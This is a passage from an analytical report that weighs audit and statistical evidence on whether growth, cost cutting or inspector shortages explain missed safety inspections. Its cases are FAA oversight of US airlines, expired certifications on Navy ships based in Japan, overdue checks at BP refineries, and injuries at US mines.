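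In its reply to the draft, the FAA agreed at least partly with all nine recommendations but rejected the idea that greater risk should always lead to more inspections. It argued that inspectors could never police millions of flights and maintenance jobs, so they should collect enough data to judge how well an airline manages its own processes. It added that the previous three years had been the safest in airline history. The DOT Office of Inspector General answered that, under the FAA's own guidance, inspectors were supposed to inspect more when they identified higher risk.

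The FAA was right that the planned number of inspections isn't necessarily the number needed. But inspectors had chosen these inspections to collect data, and leaving a quarter of them unfinished meant they had less data for judging the airlines. The safety record is weak evidence that any one year's inspections were adequate, because fatal airline crashes are so rare that several years can pass without one even if oversight has got worse.

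### Allegiant and SkyWest

The Tampa Bay Times described Allegiant Air, a low-cost airline, as run by a founder of ValuJet. Allegiant carried about 14 million passengers in 2018 and grew faster than the industry. After a series of engine shutdowns, aborted take-offs and unscheduled landings, members of Congress requested the audit that the DOT Office of Inspector General published as *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety* (2019).

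The auditors examined how FAA inspectors had handled maintenance problems at Allegiant, including 36 in-flight engine shutdowns in its MD-80s since 2011. Inspectors had not consistently documented the risks or correctly identified the underlying causes. The auditors attributed this to inspectors not following FAA guidance that required them to document changes in their oversight after finding increased risk. They also criticised the FAA's policy on violations because it had no instruction to consider how severe the outcome had been.

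The FAA agreed with eight of the nine recommendations and partly with the other. Allegiant said it "vehemently" disputed any suggestion that safety was not at the heart of its operation, according to ch-aviation.

Growth is part of the background to this audit, but the auditors don't use it to explain their findings. A count of 36 engine shutdowns doesn't show whether engines became less reliable unless the number of flights is also known. The auditors' finding about guidance doesn't rule out other reasons an inspector might fail to document a risk, such as lack of time, carelessness or unwillingness to create more work.

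A July 2025 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's local office had left problems with SkyWest Airlines' "remote return to service" unresolved for more than four years. The term means clearing an aircraft to fly after maintenance without the person who approves it being there. The office had 32 such issues to resolve, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA has not resolved ongoing issues in SkyWest maintenance*, and AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices* reports that the FAA had addressed 26 of them since 2021.

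The auditors said that staff turnover, leadership changes, poor communication and delays in getting SkyWest's data had slowed the work. They did not list growth among the reasons. They also found that inspectors didn't always notice when the same violation recurred. The FAA largely accepted the seven recommendations. In a statement quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Report Criticizes FAA Oversight of SkyWest*, SkyWest said it had taken many steps to help the office through several staff changes.

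### Virtual inspections at United

The inspector general chose United partly because of a series of incidents in early 2024, including a wheel that fell off an aircraft during take-off. The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025, according to Yamat's *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* (2026). FAA policy requires inspectors to postpone an on-site inspection if they lack the staff or travel money. Inspectors told the auditors that their managers had instructed them to inspect virtually instead.

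The FAA's United office did about 40% of its on-site inspections of maintenance facilities virtually in 2024, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026). Auditors reviewed 33 reports of virtual inspections and found that inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable" in nearly half of them. Under FAA guidance, that answer is meant for operational obstacles, such as having to assess de-icing in summer, according to Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues*.

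If those 33 reports are typical and inspections have similar numbers of questions, inspectors left at least about a tenth of all questions unanswered (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). These inspections took place but were incomplete, whereas a postponed inspection would have appeared as late or missed.

A third of the office's authorised posts were also vacant in July 2025, and the auditors said it didn't have enough staff to monitor United's growing fleet. Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines* reports that the office had four inspectors for more than 520 Boeing 737s. Two more inspectors oversaw work on over 2,000 engines, and one of them planned to retire in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the auditors also judged the travel budget insufficient.

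The FAA said it had continued with virtual inspections to avoid interrupting its surveillance. It agreed with five of the six recommendations and partly with the sixth, which called for a policy on when to postpone inspections. The FAA said it already had such a policy but would make it clearer. It had finished its own review of United in October 2024 and found no significant safety issues. That provides some reassurance about the airline's maintenance, but it comes from the agency whose inspections the auditors were criticising.

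### Growth, contraction or too few inspectors

In 2003, FAA inspectors left 26% of planned inspections unfinished at airlines that were cutting back, so growth can't be the general explanation for unfinished inspections. Contraction doesn't explain the pattern well either. United and US Airways both filed for bankruptcy in 2002, yet inspectors left 42% of planned inspections unfinished at United and only 15% at US Airways.

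The FAA office overseeing United left 42% of planned inspections unfinished in 2003, when the airline was shrinking, and did about 40% of its on-site inspections virtually in 2024, when the airline was growing. These percentages measure different lapses, so their similarity may be a coincidence. But auditors heard about shortages of staff and travel money both times, which suggests that the FAA's resources may matter more than whether the airline is growing or shrinking.

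A shortage of inspectors is probably the best explanation for the lapses at United, but the 2003 evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Managers who miss a target have an obvious reason to blame a lack of staff. The total number of FAA safety inspectors had been fairly stable since 2001, and the auditors don't report how many inspectors each office had for its planned work. Staffing could explain the difference between United and US Airways, but so could better management or a more realistic plan. The auditors gave other reasons at Allegiant and SkyWest.

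Growth can also cause a shortage of inspectors. The FAA's staffing rules allowed four inspectors for more than 520 aircraft, so they may not require more as a fleet expands. This is capacity lag at the regulator, whose funding doesn't automatically rise when an airline buys aircraft. Vacancies also increase each inspector's workload. When a third of posts are empty, each remaining inspector has 50% more work than in a full office, the same increase that a full office would face if the airline grew by half. Unless United's fleet had grown by half since the FAA last set the number of posts, vacancies probably added more to the workload than growth did.

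Contraction can also increase inspectors' work. When one network carrier closed a major maintenance facility, it cut its number of mechanics by 41% and moved the maintenance to four other sites, so FAA inspectors had unfamiliar arrangements to examine. They found serious problems at the site that took on most of the maintenance but didn't revise their inspection plan. An airline that opens four new sites would create a similar need for inspection. The number of changes at an airline may therefore predict the FAA's workload better than the airline's fleet size does.

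The FAA could test these explanations with records from all its airline offices. For each office, it would compare the share of planned on-site inspections completed in person with the number of inspectors, the number of vacancies, and changes in the airline's fleet and sites. If equally well-staffed offices fell behind only when their airlines grew, that would suggest that growth was the cause. If offices with many vacancies fell behind even at stable airlines, the shortage of inspectors would be the better explanation. The FAA would have to use plans that inspectors made before they knew how much they could finish, because otherwise the offices that recorded the fewest risks would appear to perform best.

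## Records of overdue checks in the US Navy and at BP refineries

The US Navy and the oil company BP both recorded checks that their people had not done on time, and outside reviewers have published some of the figures. Unlike the FAA's unfinished inspections, these overdue checks show how well the operators kept to their own schedules. Each organisation had grown in one sense, the Navy by basing more ships overseas and BP by merging with other oil companies.

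### Expired certifications in Japan

US warship crews need certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare, which expire unless the crew renews them. In January 2015, 7% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. By June 2017 the share was 37%, and more than two-thirds of those expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, gave these figures to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

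CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. The television station KJRH, which carried the same story, reported that the most common reason for the lapses was the ships' operational schedule.

Pendleton connected the lapses to overseas basing, which had doubled since 2006. But most of the additional ships went to Bahrain.

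| Home port | Ships in 2006 | Ships in 2014 | Ships in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Bahrain | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Italy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 36 | 40 |

More time on deployment is a better explanation for the increase in expired certifications than growth. The number of ships in Japan rose by 24% in 11 years, or about 2% a year, which is far below any usual threshold for rapid growth. It rose by only two after 2014, while the share of expired certifications increased more than fivefold. The Navy as a whole shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017 but kept about 100 deployed, so the average ship spent about 20% more time on deployment (333/277 = 1.20).

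According to Pendleton, planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan allotted 67% of their time to deployment, 33% to maintenance and none to training. Schedules for those based in the US set aside 26% for training. The crews in Japan trained at sea or in the short gaps between voyages, which Navy staff called a "train on the margins" approach. Yet the Navy's manual said that ships based overseas should maintain maximum training, because they always had to be ready for complex operations.

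GAO had already reported the lack of training time in May 2015, when few certifications had expired, so it can't fully explain the later rise. Crews may have had enough spare days then and fewer later. The effect of missed training may also have been delayed, because a crew that stops training properly can look up to date until its old certifications expire. Figures for only two dates can't show whether the share of expired certifications rose steadily or jumped.

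### How the lapses became routine

Ships sometimes sailed with expired certifications. The Department of Defense agreed in 2015 that ships based overseas needed a sustainable schedule, and reported that it had developed one. In August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials told GAO that the new schedule for cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review. By then, officials had known about the problem for two years while the ships kept sailing. This is consistent with normalisation of deviance, but officials may still have considered the lapses unacceptable and been held up by ordinary bureaucratic delay.

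Maintenance waivers were also increasing, according to USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017). A waiver is formal permission to depart from a requirement, so it can turn overdue work into an authorised delay. That may be sensible if a ship is urgently needed and someone has assessed the risk. But if commanders can get a waiver whenever the schedule is tight, the due date no longer limits how much a ship sails. The number of requests the Navy refused would help show whether its waiver process was a real control.

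### The 2017 collisions

Two of the destroyers based in Japan, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with other ships in the summer of 2017, killing 17 sailors. The Fitzgerald's crew lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain's lacked six of ten, though the Navy objected to these findings, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). Pendleton told Congress that September that the exact causes were not yet known, though he thought high demand and too few ships were likely factors (The Maritime Executive, 2017).

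A crew whose certification expired was not reassessed in time, but it might still have passed. The Navy had four significant accidents at sea between January and August 2017. Three involved ships from Yokosuka in Japan, so at least five of the eight ships that CNN counted as having expired certifications in seamanship and the two other areas had no such accident. The fourth accident involved a US-based ship, and Navy officials had told GAO that US-based crews were, with few exceptions, fully certified before deploying.

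Only 13 of the Navy's 277 ships were based in Yokosuka, yet they had three of the four accidents. Those ships also spent more time deployed, which gave them more chances to collide even if their crews were just as skilled as other crews. To connect the lapses to the collisions, investigators would have to identify a mistake that the overdue training covered and show that a recently certified crew would probably have avoided it.

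### Training recovered before maintenance

A later GAO summary, reprinted in Professional Mariner, reported that the Navy had made significant progress in training crews to the required standard before deployment but had completed only 30% of ship maintenance on time since the 2012 fiscal year. Maintenance counts as on time if the ship leaves when planned, so the figure also depends on how well planners estimated the work. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (2019) counted more than 33,700 unplanned extra days in maintenance since 2014 and listed insufficient shipyard capacity and a shortage of skilled workers among the causes.

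Capacity lag could explain the difference. The Navy can schedule training fairly quickly, but skilled shipyard workers take years to train. In 2016, after the public shipyards had begun hiring, 32% of their employees had less than five years' experience, and officials told GAO that the workforce would need several years to become fully productive. But the collisions had also drawn attention to training, and the more flexible certification rules the Navy introduced in late 2018 might have reduced lapses on their own.

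Deferred maintenance left ships in worse condition when they reached the yards, so repairs took longer and left less time for training, much as the capability trap predicts. In 2022, members of Congress were still complaining about a GAO report that found staff shortages, inadequate training and missing data in the Navy's ship maintenance (Stars and Stripes, 2022). Missing data also makes any count of overdue work less reliable.

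In 2017 the Navy planned to expand its fleet from 275 ships in 2016 to 308 in 2021, according to Pendleton, while active-duty personnel would fall slightly, from about 329,000 to 323,000. That would have left about 12% fewer sailors per ship. GAO also found that the public shipyards couldn't support 73 of the 218 maintenance periods planned over the next 23 years, even if the fleet didn't grow.

### Overdue inspections at five refineries

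On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents. The CSB urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine safety at all its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, sent technical consultants to the refineries and read BP's earlier safety audits. Those audits included the following findings about overdue inspections and tests.

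| Refinery | Earlier audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Carson, California | 650 relief valves and 62 pressure vessels (2002) | 134 relief valves and 166 pressure vessels (2005) |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 89 safety valves, 81 vessels and 37 tanks (2002) | No total, but staff did not generally test critical alarms outside one unit (2005) |
| Texas City, Texas | "A large number" of relief systems and other equipment (2001) | Several types of equipment, with no count (2004) |
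| Toledo, Ohio | 44 safety valves (2001) | 54 safety valves (2004) |
| Whiting, Indiana | More than 10% of relief valves (2001) | 100 relief valves and 534 alarm components (2003) |

A relief or safety valve opens to release excess pressure, so a stuck valve may go unnoticed until the pressure rises too high. The consultants found extensive backlogs at all five refineries in 2006, with some inspections years late.

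A check was overdue once it passed the date the refinery itself had set. Each refinery chose its own intervals, guided by industry codes and its own experience, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. A valve last tested four years ago is overdue at a refinery with a three-year interval but not at one with a five-year interval. Staff could also postpone a due date. At Toledo, auditors found that staff were postponing inspections of ten relief valves without documenting a technical reason or assessing the risk. Whiting had extended many due dates without a well-defined system for deciding when to do so. These extensions would have made the backlogs look smaller.

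Other errors made a backlog look larger. In 2006 almost 20% of Whiting's measurements for detecting thin pipes and vessels were overdue, but BP later decided that many of the locations weren't critical or didn't need measuring. The rise in overdue vessels at Carson is also uncertain, because the 2005 figure adds 46 vessels due for internal inspection to 120 due for wall-thickness measurements, and some vessels may have been counted twice.

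The panel noticed that BP often found overdue items, made a concerted effort to clear them, and then let the list grow again before the next audit. A single count could therefore be misleading, depending on whether auditors arrived before or after one of these efforts.

### Punctual checks that missed the hazard

The refineries were much more punctual with their process hazard analyses, in which a team works out what could go wrong in a unit and how to prevent it. The consultants found that BP had met the schedule for every analysis they reviewed. But in six of the 11 analyses they sampled at Carson, the teams had not fully considered the chemical hazards. One team had not addressed the hazards of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, in a process for removing it from water. In the analyses sampled at Toledo and Whiting, the teams had not adequately considered unusual conditions such as equipment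 failing during start-up.

A routine check at Whiting also found a defect but did not lead to a repair. Some relief valves sit behind a rupture disk, a thin barrier designed to burst when the pressure on one side is high enough. If the disk has a pinhole leak, pressure builds up on the other side too, and the disk won't burst until the pressure is much higher than the designers intended. Operators therefore record the pressure in the space between the disk and the valve. On one tower, the quarterly logs for two years showed raised pressure in seven of the eight spaces, but nobody wrote the work orders that BP's procedures required. A count of completed checks would not have revealed this problem. The consultants believed that staff did not understand that a pinhole leak could disable the protection.

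### Merger, cost cutting or weak follow-up

BP acquired four of the five refineries when it took over the oil companies Amoco and ARCO. Growth by merger need not cause capacity lag, because an acquired refinery brings its own inspectors and equipment. Toledo was the only refinery that had not belonged to either company. Its count of overdue safety valves rose between audits, and in the panel's survey 56% of its operators disagreed that their refinery gave inspection and maintenance high priority. The figure was 37% at Texas City, 26% at Whiting, 19% at Carson and 13% at Cherry Point. If the mergers were the main problem, Toledo should have done better than the others, though one refinery is not enough to settle the question.

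The mergers may still have made oversight harder. By the time safety data formally reached the head of BP's refining and marketing business, it no longer distinguished one refinery from another. Vaughan's theory of structural secrecy predicts that such detail will be lost as an organisation grows.

Cost cutting has more direct support as an explanation. After the merger with Amoco, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the refineries, and refinery executives issued a "challenge" to cut budgets by another 25% for 2005. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, which describes the CSB's report, says the cuts left Texas City with fewer operators, a smaller training budget and poorer equipment maintenance. The CSB also blamed cost cutting by Amoco in the 1990s, before the merger. According to EHS Today, BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety and noted that its own investigation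 had not identified funding decisions as a root cause.

The panel couldn't determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, although it believed that the company had not always provided enough resources. According to The Independent, the panel did not have access to the refineries' budget requests, so it couldn't have traced a lapse to a particular budget cut. Comparing each refinery's maintenance budget with its backlog in the following years would be a much better test.

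Weak follow-up also explains some of the overdue checks. All five refineries had scorecards showing the status of inspections, so managers could see which checks were overdue. Tracking was worse at some refineries than at others. Texas City planned interval-based and risk-based inspections in separate systems, and Whiting had left some safety alarms out of its maintenance programme. At Cherry Point, staff had closed an audit finding about untested fire-water systems, but the next auditors found that they had done so "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

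Carson's figures fit both weak follow-up and cost pressure. The refinery's count of overdue relief valves fell by 79% in about three years, which suggests that it could clear most of a backlog when managers made that a priority. But the number of overdue vessels apparently rose over the same period, so managers may have moved people from one job to the other because they didn't have enough for both. Either explanation seems more likely than the mergers.

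### Comparing the two records

The Navy figure measures adherence better because it is a share of all certifications, whereas most of the BP figures are counts with no total to compare them with. But the Navy record is much narrower, covering one group of ships on two dates, while the BP audits cover five refineries and many kinds of equipment.

The Navy and BP supplied the figures themselves, and both had a reason to make themselves look good. GAO analysed the Navy's data. BP's auditors were almost all BP employees, though from outside the refinery under review, and their visits typically lasted a week. The panel's consultants believed that several of the problems they found at Whiting and Toledo had existed during an earlier audit, when BP's auditors missed them. The published backlogs may therefore be too low, even allowing for unnecessary items such as some of Whiting's thickness measurements.

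Surveys can reveal problems that staff leave out of the records, but the BP survey shows how much the wording matters. Only 4–6% of contractors disagreed that alarms and similar safety devices were regularly tested, yet 42–59% agreed that process equipment was "not regularly" tested. The questions covered different equipment, but some contractors may have missed the "not".

The natural comparison for the crews in Japan is with US-based crews. Officials said that nearly all US-based crews were fully certified before they deployed, which is when crews should be best prepared, but the 37% covers every cruiser and destroyer crew in Japan on a single date. A fair comparison would measure both groups on the same date and also when they deployed. It would still reflect tempo more than growth, because neither group was expanding quickly.

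BP has no such comparison group because the panel made no findings about other companies. It did, however, doubt that the problems were unique to BP. Comparing refineries that changed owners without budget cuts with refineries that had cuts but no change of owner would help separate the two effects. Reviewers would have to apply the same inspection intervals to all of them and repeat a sample of the completed checks.

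## Statistical comparisons of growing and other firms

The Navy and BP records lack a good comparison group. Economists can sometimes find one when something outside a firm's control changes the demand for its product. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in world metal prices this way to study injuries and safety violations at US mines. It comes closest to a causal test of what happens to safety when a firm suddenly has reason to produce more.

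### Metal prices and mine safety

Ambitious managers might both expand a mine and neglect its safety, so growth and neglect could occur together without one causing the other. Studying growth that follows a jump in the world price of silver avoids this problem because no single US mine can cause such a jump. The United States produced less than 10% of the world's output of every metal in the study except molybdenum. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to mine safety. For example, when the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad, which lowered the price of aluminium but had little effect on the prices of other metals.

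The main analysis by Charles and colleagues covers 16 commodities and about 1,750 mines from 1983 to 2015. They relate the change in each mine's injuries from a year earlier to the latest yearly change in the price of its metal. They adjust for anything that affected all mines in a given year or season. In effect, they compare mines whose metal had become more expensive with mines whose metal had not.

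The table converts their estimates into the effect of a 10% price increase. The 95% intervals come from the standard errors in the study.

| Outcome in the next quarter | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | +2.3% | 1.5% to 3.1% |
| Hours worked | +3.2% | 1.8% to 4.6% |
| Injuries and illnesses | +1.3% | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +1.5% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
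| Safety violations | +1.3% | 0.4% to 2.1% |
| High-negligence violations | +0.5% | 0.1% to 0.9% |

Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, record the violations. Charles and colleagues count only those found at routine inspections, because an accident can trigger other kinds of inspection. A violation counts as high negligence when the operator was in a position to know about the danger and had no mitigating excuse. The increase in high-negligence violations suggests that managers, and not only miners, were paying less attention to safety.

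Future prices had no relationship with current injuries, as expected, since mines can't respond to prices that haven't been set yet. Prices from more than a year earlier had no clear effect either, which counts somewhat against the theory that a temporary surge in work permanently lowers standards, at least those that affect injuries.

However, the estimates for injuries and hours are hard to reconcile. If injuries rise by 1.3% and hours by 3.2%, injuries per hour should fall by nearly 2%, but Charles and colleagues estimate that they rise by 1.5%. The likely reason is how they handle quarters without any injuries. Zero has no logarithm, so they add a small amount to each figure before taking logs. This gives a lot of weight to mines that go from no injuries to one, and longer hours alone make that more likely. A model designed for counts gives a similar estimate for the number of injuries,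 but with a wider interval that just includes zero. Adjusting that model for hours worked would better test whether each hour became more dangerous, but they don't report doing this. The increase in the number of injuries is therefore better established than the increase in risk per hour.

The violation counts have a similar problem, because Charles and colleagues do not divide them by the size of the mine. An inspector can find more faults in a mine with more people and machines at work. Violations rose by less than hours did, so the mines may have complied with the rules about as well as before for the amount of work they were doing.

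The study is also about price changes rather than growth itself. On these estimates, the price of a metal would have to more than double for a mine to increase its workforce by 20%, Eurostat's yearly threshold for high growth, so most of the evidence concerns much slower expansion. A higher price also gives managers a reason to rush even if the mine stays the same size. Underground mines, which can expand more easily than surface mines, had about twice the increase in employment and a somewhat larger increase in injuries. This is consistent with growth being part of the cause, but expanding underground can also mean digging in less stable ground.

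### Cash without pressure to produce

When the price of a mine's output rises, each hour that miners spend on training or maintenance costs more in lost revenue, so managers have a reason to cut both. But the mine also earns more, so it can more easily afford to replace worn-out equipment. Since injuries rose, the pressure to produce seems to have outweighed the benefit of the extra money.

To measure the effect of money separately, Charles and colleagues studied 79 firms that owned mines producing different metals. If a firm owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more cash to spend on the gold mine. An hour of gold production is worth no more than before, so the gold mine's managers have no new reason to skip maintenance.

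A 10% rise in the average price of the metals produced by a firm's other mines reduced injuries at a mine by about 0.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 0.3%. In the same mines, a 10% rise in the price of a mine's own metal increased injuries by about 1.1%. The two figures don't measure the relative importance of cash and pressure, because a firm may pass on only some of its extra income to the mine. As a check, Charles and colleagues repeated the analysis with the price of a randomly chosen metal that the firm didn't produce, and found no effect.

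Together, these results suggest that lack of money and pressure to produce both contribute to unsafe work, and that pressure to produce seems to have the larger effect when prices rise. If mines neglected safety mainly because they lacked money, injuries should have fallen when their own metal became more expensive, and if money made no difference, the price of another mine's metal shouldn't have mattered. A growing firm therefore can't assume that higher revenue will protect its safety work if every hour of lost production also costs more.

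The fall in injuries has another possible explanation. Charles and colleagues note that a firm might move its safety managers from the mine whose product is rising in price to its other mines, where lost time costs less. The other mines would then have become safer because they gained skilled staff, and the busiest mine would have lost the safety managers it needed most.

The trade-off between output and safety also appears when mines slow down. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state (*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*). In the second year after the disaster, productivity was 11% lower and accident rates were 18% to 80% lower. They also found some evidence that mines employed more managers. The range for accidents is very wide, and regulators may have been stricter after a disaster, but the direction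 of the changes is consistent with the evidence from metal prices.

Charles and colleagues cite two related studies of other kinds of firm. Hummels and colleagues (2016) found more injuries and sickness among workers when demand for their firms' exports rose. Such a rise is closer to lasting growth than a brief change in a metal price is. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at companies that only just met investors' earnings expectations than at those that missed or comfortably beat them, though a company can be under pressure to meet expectations without growing.

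### New airlines after deregulation

Researchers compared the safety of established US airlines with that of airlines that entered the market after the government deregulated it in 1978. New airlines usually grow quickly from a small base, so these comparisons provide indirect evidence about growth. In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) tried to explain why the researchers reached very different conclusions.

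Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that passengers on the new jet airlines were about twelve times as likely to die per flight as passengers on the major established airlines. Other studies that Rose reviews found little difference or even an advantage for the new airlines.

| Study | What it compares | New airlines relative to established ones |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | Passengers' risk of death per flight, 1979–86 | About twelve times as high |
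| Oster and Zorn (1989) | Fatal accidents per million departures, 1979–85 | 0.90 against 0.22 |
| Kanafani and Keeler (1989) | All accidents per million departures, 1982–85 | No significant difference |
| Evans (1989) | All accidents, adjusted for other factors, 1971–87 | About half as high |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether to count only fatal accidents or all accidents. Only three of the 19 new airlines in Barnett and Higgins's group had an accident that killed passengers, and each had only one. A group of airlines that averaged three such accidents over a period of that length could easily have had one or six by chance. If we treat the established airlines' risk as known, the new airlines' risk could have been anywhere from about 2.5 to 35 times as high. The new airlines' passengers probably faced a higher risk, but three accidents are too few to show how much higher.

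Most new airlines had no fatal accidents, but this is weak evidence that they were safe. An airline making 100,000 departures a year for five years would have about a 90% chance of no fatal accidents at the established airlines' rate of 0.22 per million departures, and about a 64% chance at the new airlines' rate of 0.90.

Counting all accidents gives researchers more events to analyse, but many of the added accidents are non-fatal and may have different causes from fatal ones. Kanafani and Keeler studied 25 new airlines, whose accident rates varied so much that a moderate difference from the established airlines would have been hard to detect. Evans thought new airlines might do better because regulators examined them more closely. ValuJet's later history shows that regulators can fail to keep up with a new airline.

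The results also depend on which airlines are counted as new. World Airlines had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, which gave it a rate of 51 per million departures because it flew so little. Researchers counted it as new because it had only recently started scheduled flights between states, but it had been flying charters before deregulation. Even if its accidents were connected with growth or inexperience, the company was not new to operating aircraft.

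Some evidence suggests that inexperience contributes to accidents. Oster and Zorn attributed 0.60 accidents per million departures to pilot error at the new airlines, compared with 0.16 at the major established ones. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents. These results are better evidence about flying than about maintenance, though a young airline may lack experience in both.

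Two other findings bear more directly on scheduled checks. Kanafani and Keeler found no significant difference between FAA inspectors' ratings of new and established airlines. Kennet (1990) studied the complete maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. He found that airlines went longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but engines were no more likely to shut down. The longer intervals may therefore have been justified, although 42 engines are too few to rule out a small increase in a rare failure.

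None of these studies measured how fast each airline was growing. A new airline can stop growing once it has a few aircraft, and an old one can double its fleet, so comparing new airlines with old ones mixes growth with age, size and inexperience. The industry as a whole became safer as it grew. Passenger numbers on the largest US airlines increased by 6.6% a year between 1975 and 1985, and the accident rate continued its long decline. Better technology could have hidden some harm from that growth, but any harm was too small to reverse the trend.

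### Profits and accidents

Profitable airlines seem to have fewer accidents, particularly if they are small. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and related each one's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) to its accident rate the following year. She adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, international routes and operations in Alaska.

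In Rose's basic model, an increase of five percentage points in the operating margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents. The 95% interval runs from about 10% fewer to slightly more, so this result alone is not conclusive. Rose then compared each airline with its own average, which removes lasting differences between good and bad managers. Here, the same increase in margin was associated with about 13% fewer accidents at the smallest airlines, 9% fewer at medium-sized ones and 3% fewer at the largest. The estimate for the largest airlines could easily be due to chance.

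Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that fall short of an accident. Incidents are much more common, so their rates can be estimated more precisely. A five-point increase in margin was associated with about 19% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 13% fewer at medium-sized ones, but about 4% more at large ones. However, a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one, so changes in reporting could explain some of these differences, including the odd result for large airlines.

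Rose's findings seem to conflict with the evidence from mines, where good times brought more injuries. One possible explanation is that an airline's margin can rise for reasons that give its managers no new incentive to rush, such as cheaper administration. Such a gain is more like extra cash from another mine than a higher price for the mine's own metal. Rose did not separate the causes of higher margins, so her study can't confirm this explanation.

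Profitability is also a poor proxy for growth, since an airline can grow quickly at a loss or stay profitable for years without expanding its fleet. Rose did not test the effect of growth at a given level of profit.

### More newcomers, more injuries

New workers get hurt more often than experienced ones, so a firm's injury rate can rise when it hires quickly even if everybody's safety habits stay the same. Charles and colleagues cite Breslin and Smith (2006) and Bena and colleagues (2013) as evidence that the risk of injury falls with time in the job. In their own data, workers with less than six months at a mine accounted for about 22% of injuries. How their risk compares with that of other workers depends on their share of the workforce. If that share were 10% (an invented figure), their injury rate would be about 2.5 times that of their colleagues.

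A firm's average injury rate is proportional to 1 + n(r − 1), where n is the share of new workers and r is their injury rate relative to that of experienced workers. The table compares a stable firm, where 10% of workers are new, with the two growing firms from the earlier example of dilution. One grew by 20% and has 25% new workers, and the other doubled in size and has 50%.

| Newcomers' injury rate relative to others | Increase in average rate, growing by 20% | Increase in average rate, doubling |
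|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14% | 36% |
| 3 times | 25% | 67% |
| 4 times | 35% | 92% |

These increases apply if workers remain at higher risk for a full year. If the extra risk lasts only six months and the firm hires evenly through the year, about half as many people are at higher risk at any one time. With a relative rate of three, the firm growing by 20% would then have an average injury rate 14% higher than the stable firm's, instead of 25%.

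Charles and colleagues tested whether newcomers could explain the increase in injuries. After a 10% price rise, injuries increased by about 1.4% among workers with less than six months at the mine and by about 0.4% among those who had been there longer. They conclude that newcomers don't explain the whole increase. That may be right, but the mines also increased hours per employee by about 0.9%, so experienced workers may have had more injuries because they worked longer hours.

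The evidence on newcomers only partly supports the theory that growth dilutes experience, because it concerns injuries rather than missed defects. A new inspector might fall from ladders more often than an experienced one but work more slowly and thoroughly.

### What injuries and violations can stand in for

None of these statistical studies relates an organisation's growth to the share of scheduled checks it missed. The nearest evidence is another audit of a regulator, the Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations* (2007). US law requires MSHA to inspect every underground coal mine in full at least four times a year. The audit found that the agency failed to do the required inspections at 107 of 731 mines in 2006, according to EHS Today's *Report Cites Mine Inspection Failures* (2007).

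Government Executive's *IG* (2007) reports that between 2002 and 2006 the number of inspectors fell from 605 to 496, while the number of mechanised mining units, which the auditors used to measure workload, rose from 811 to 882. Inspectors per unit therefore fell from 0.75 to 0.56. The loss of inspectors alone would have reduced the ratio to 0.61, and the growth in workload alone would have reduced it to 0.69. The loss of inspectors therefore contributed more to the fall than the growth in mining, which was only about 2% a year.

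International Coal News reported that the auditors also blamed managers for putting too little emphasis on finishing inspections and for not matching staff to the amount of mining in each district. The agency's head, Richard Stickler, challenged the results. Even if the figures are correct, they cover government inspections, not the mines' own checks.

Government inspections seem useful, so there is some reason to expect harm when they lapse. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies. Inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (95% interval 3% to 43%). They also had a 32% lower risk of breaking safety rules, but that interval runs from 55% lower to 1% higher.

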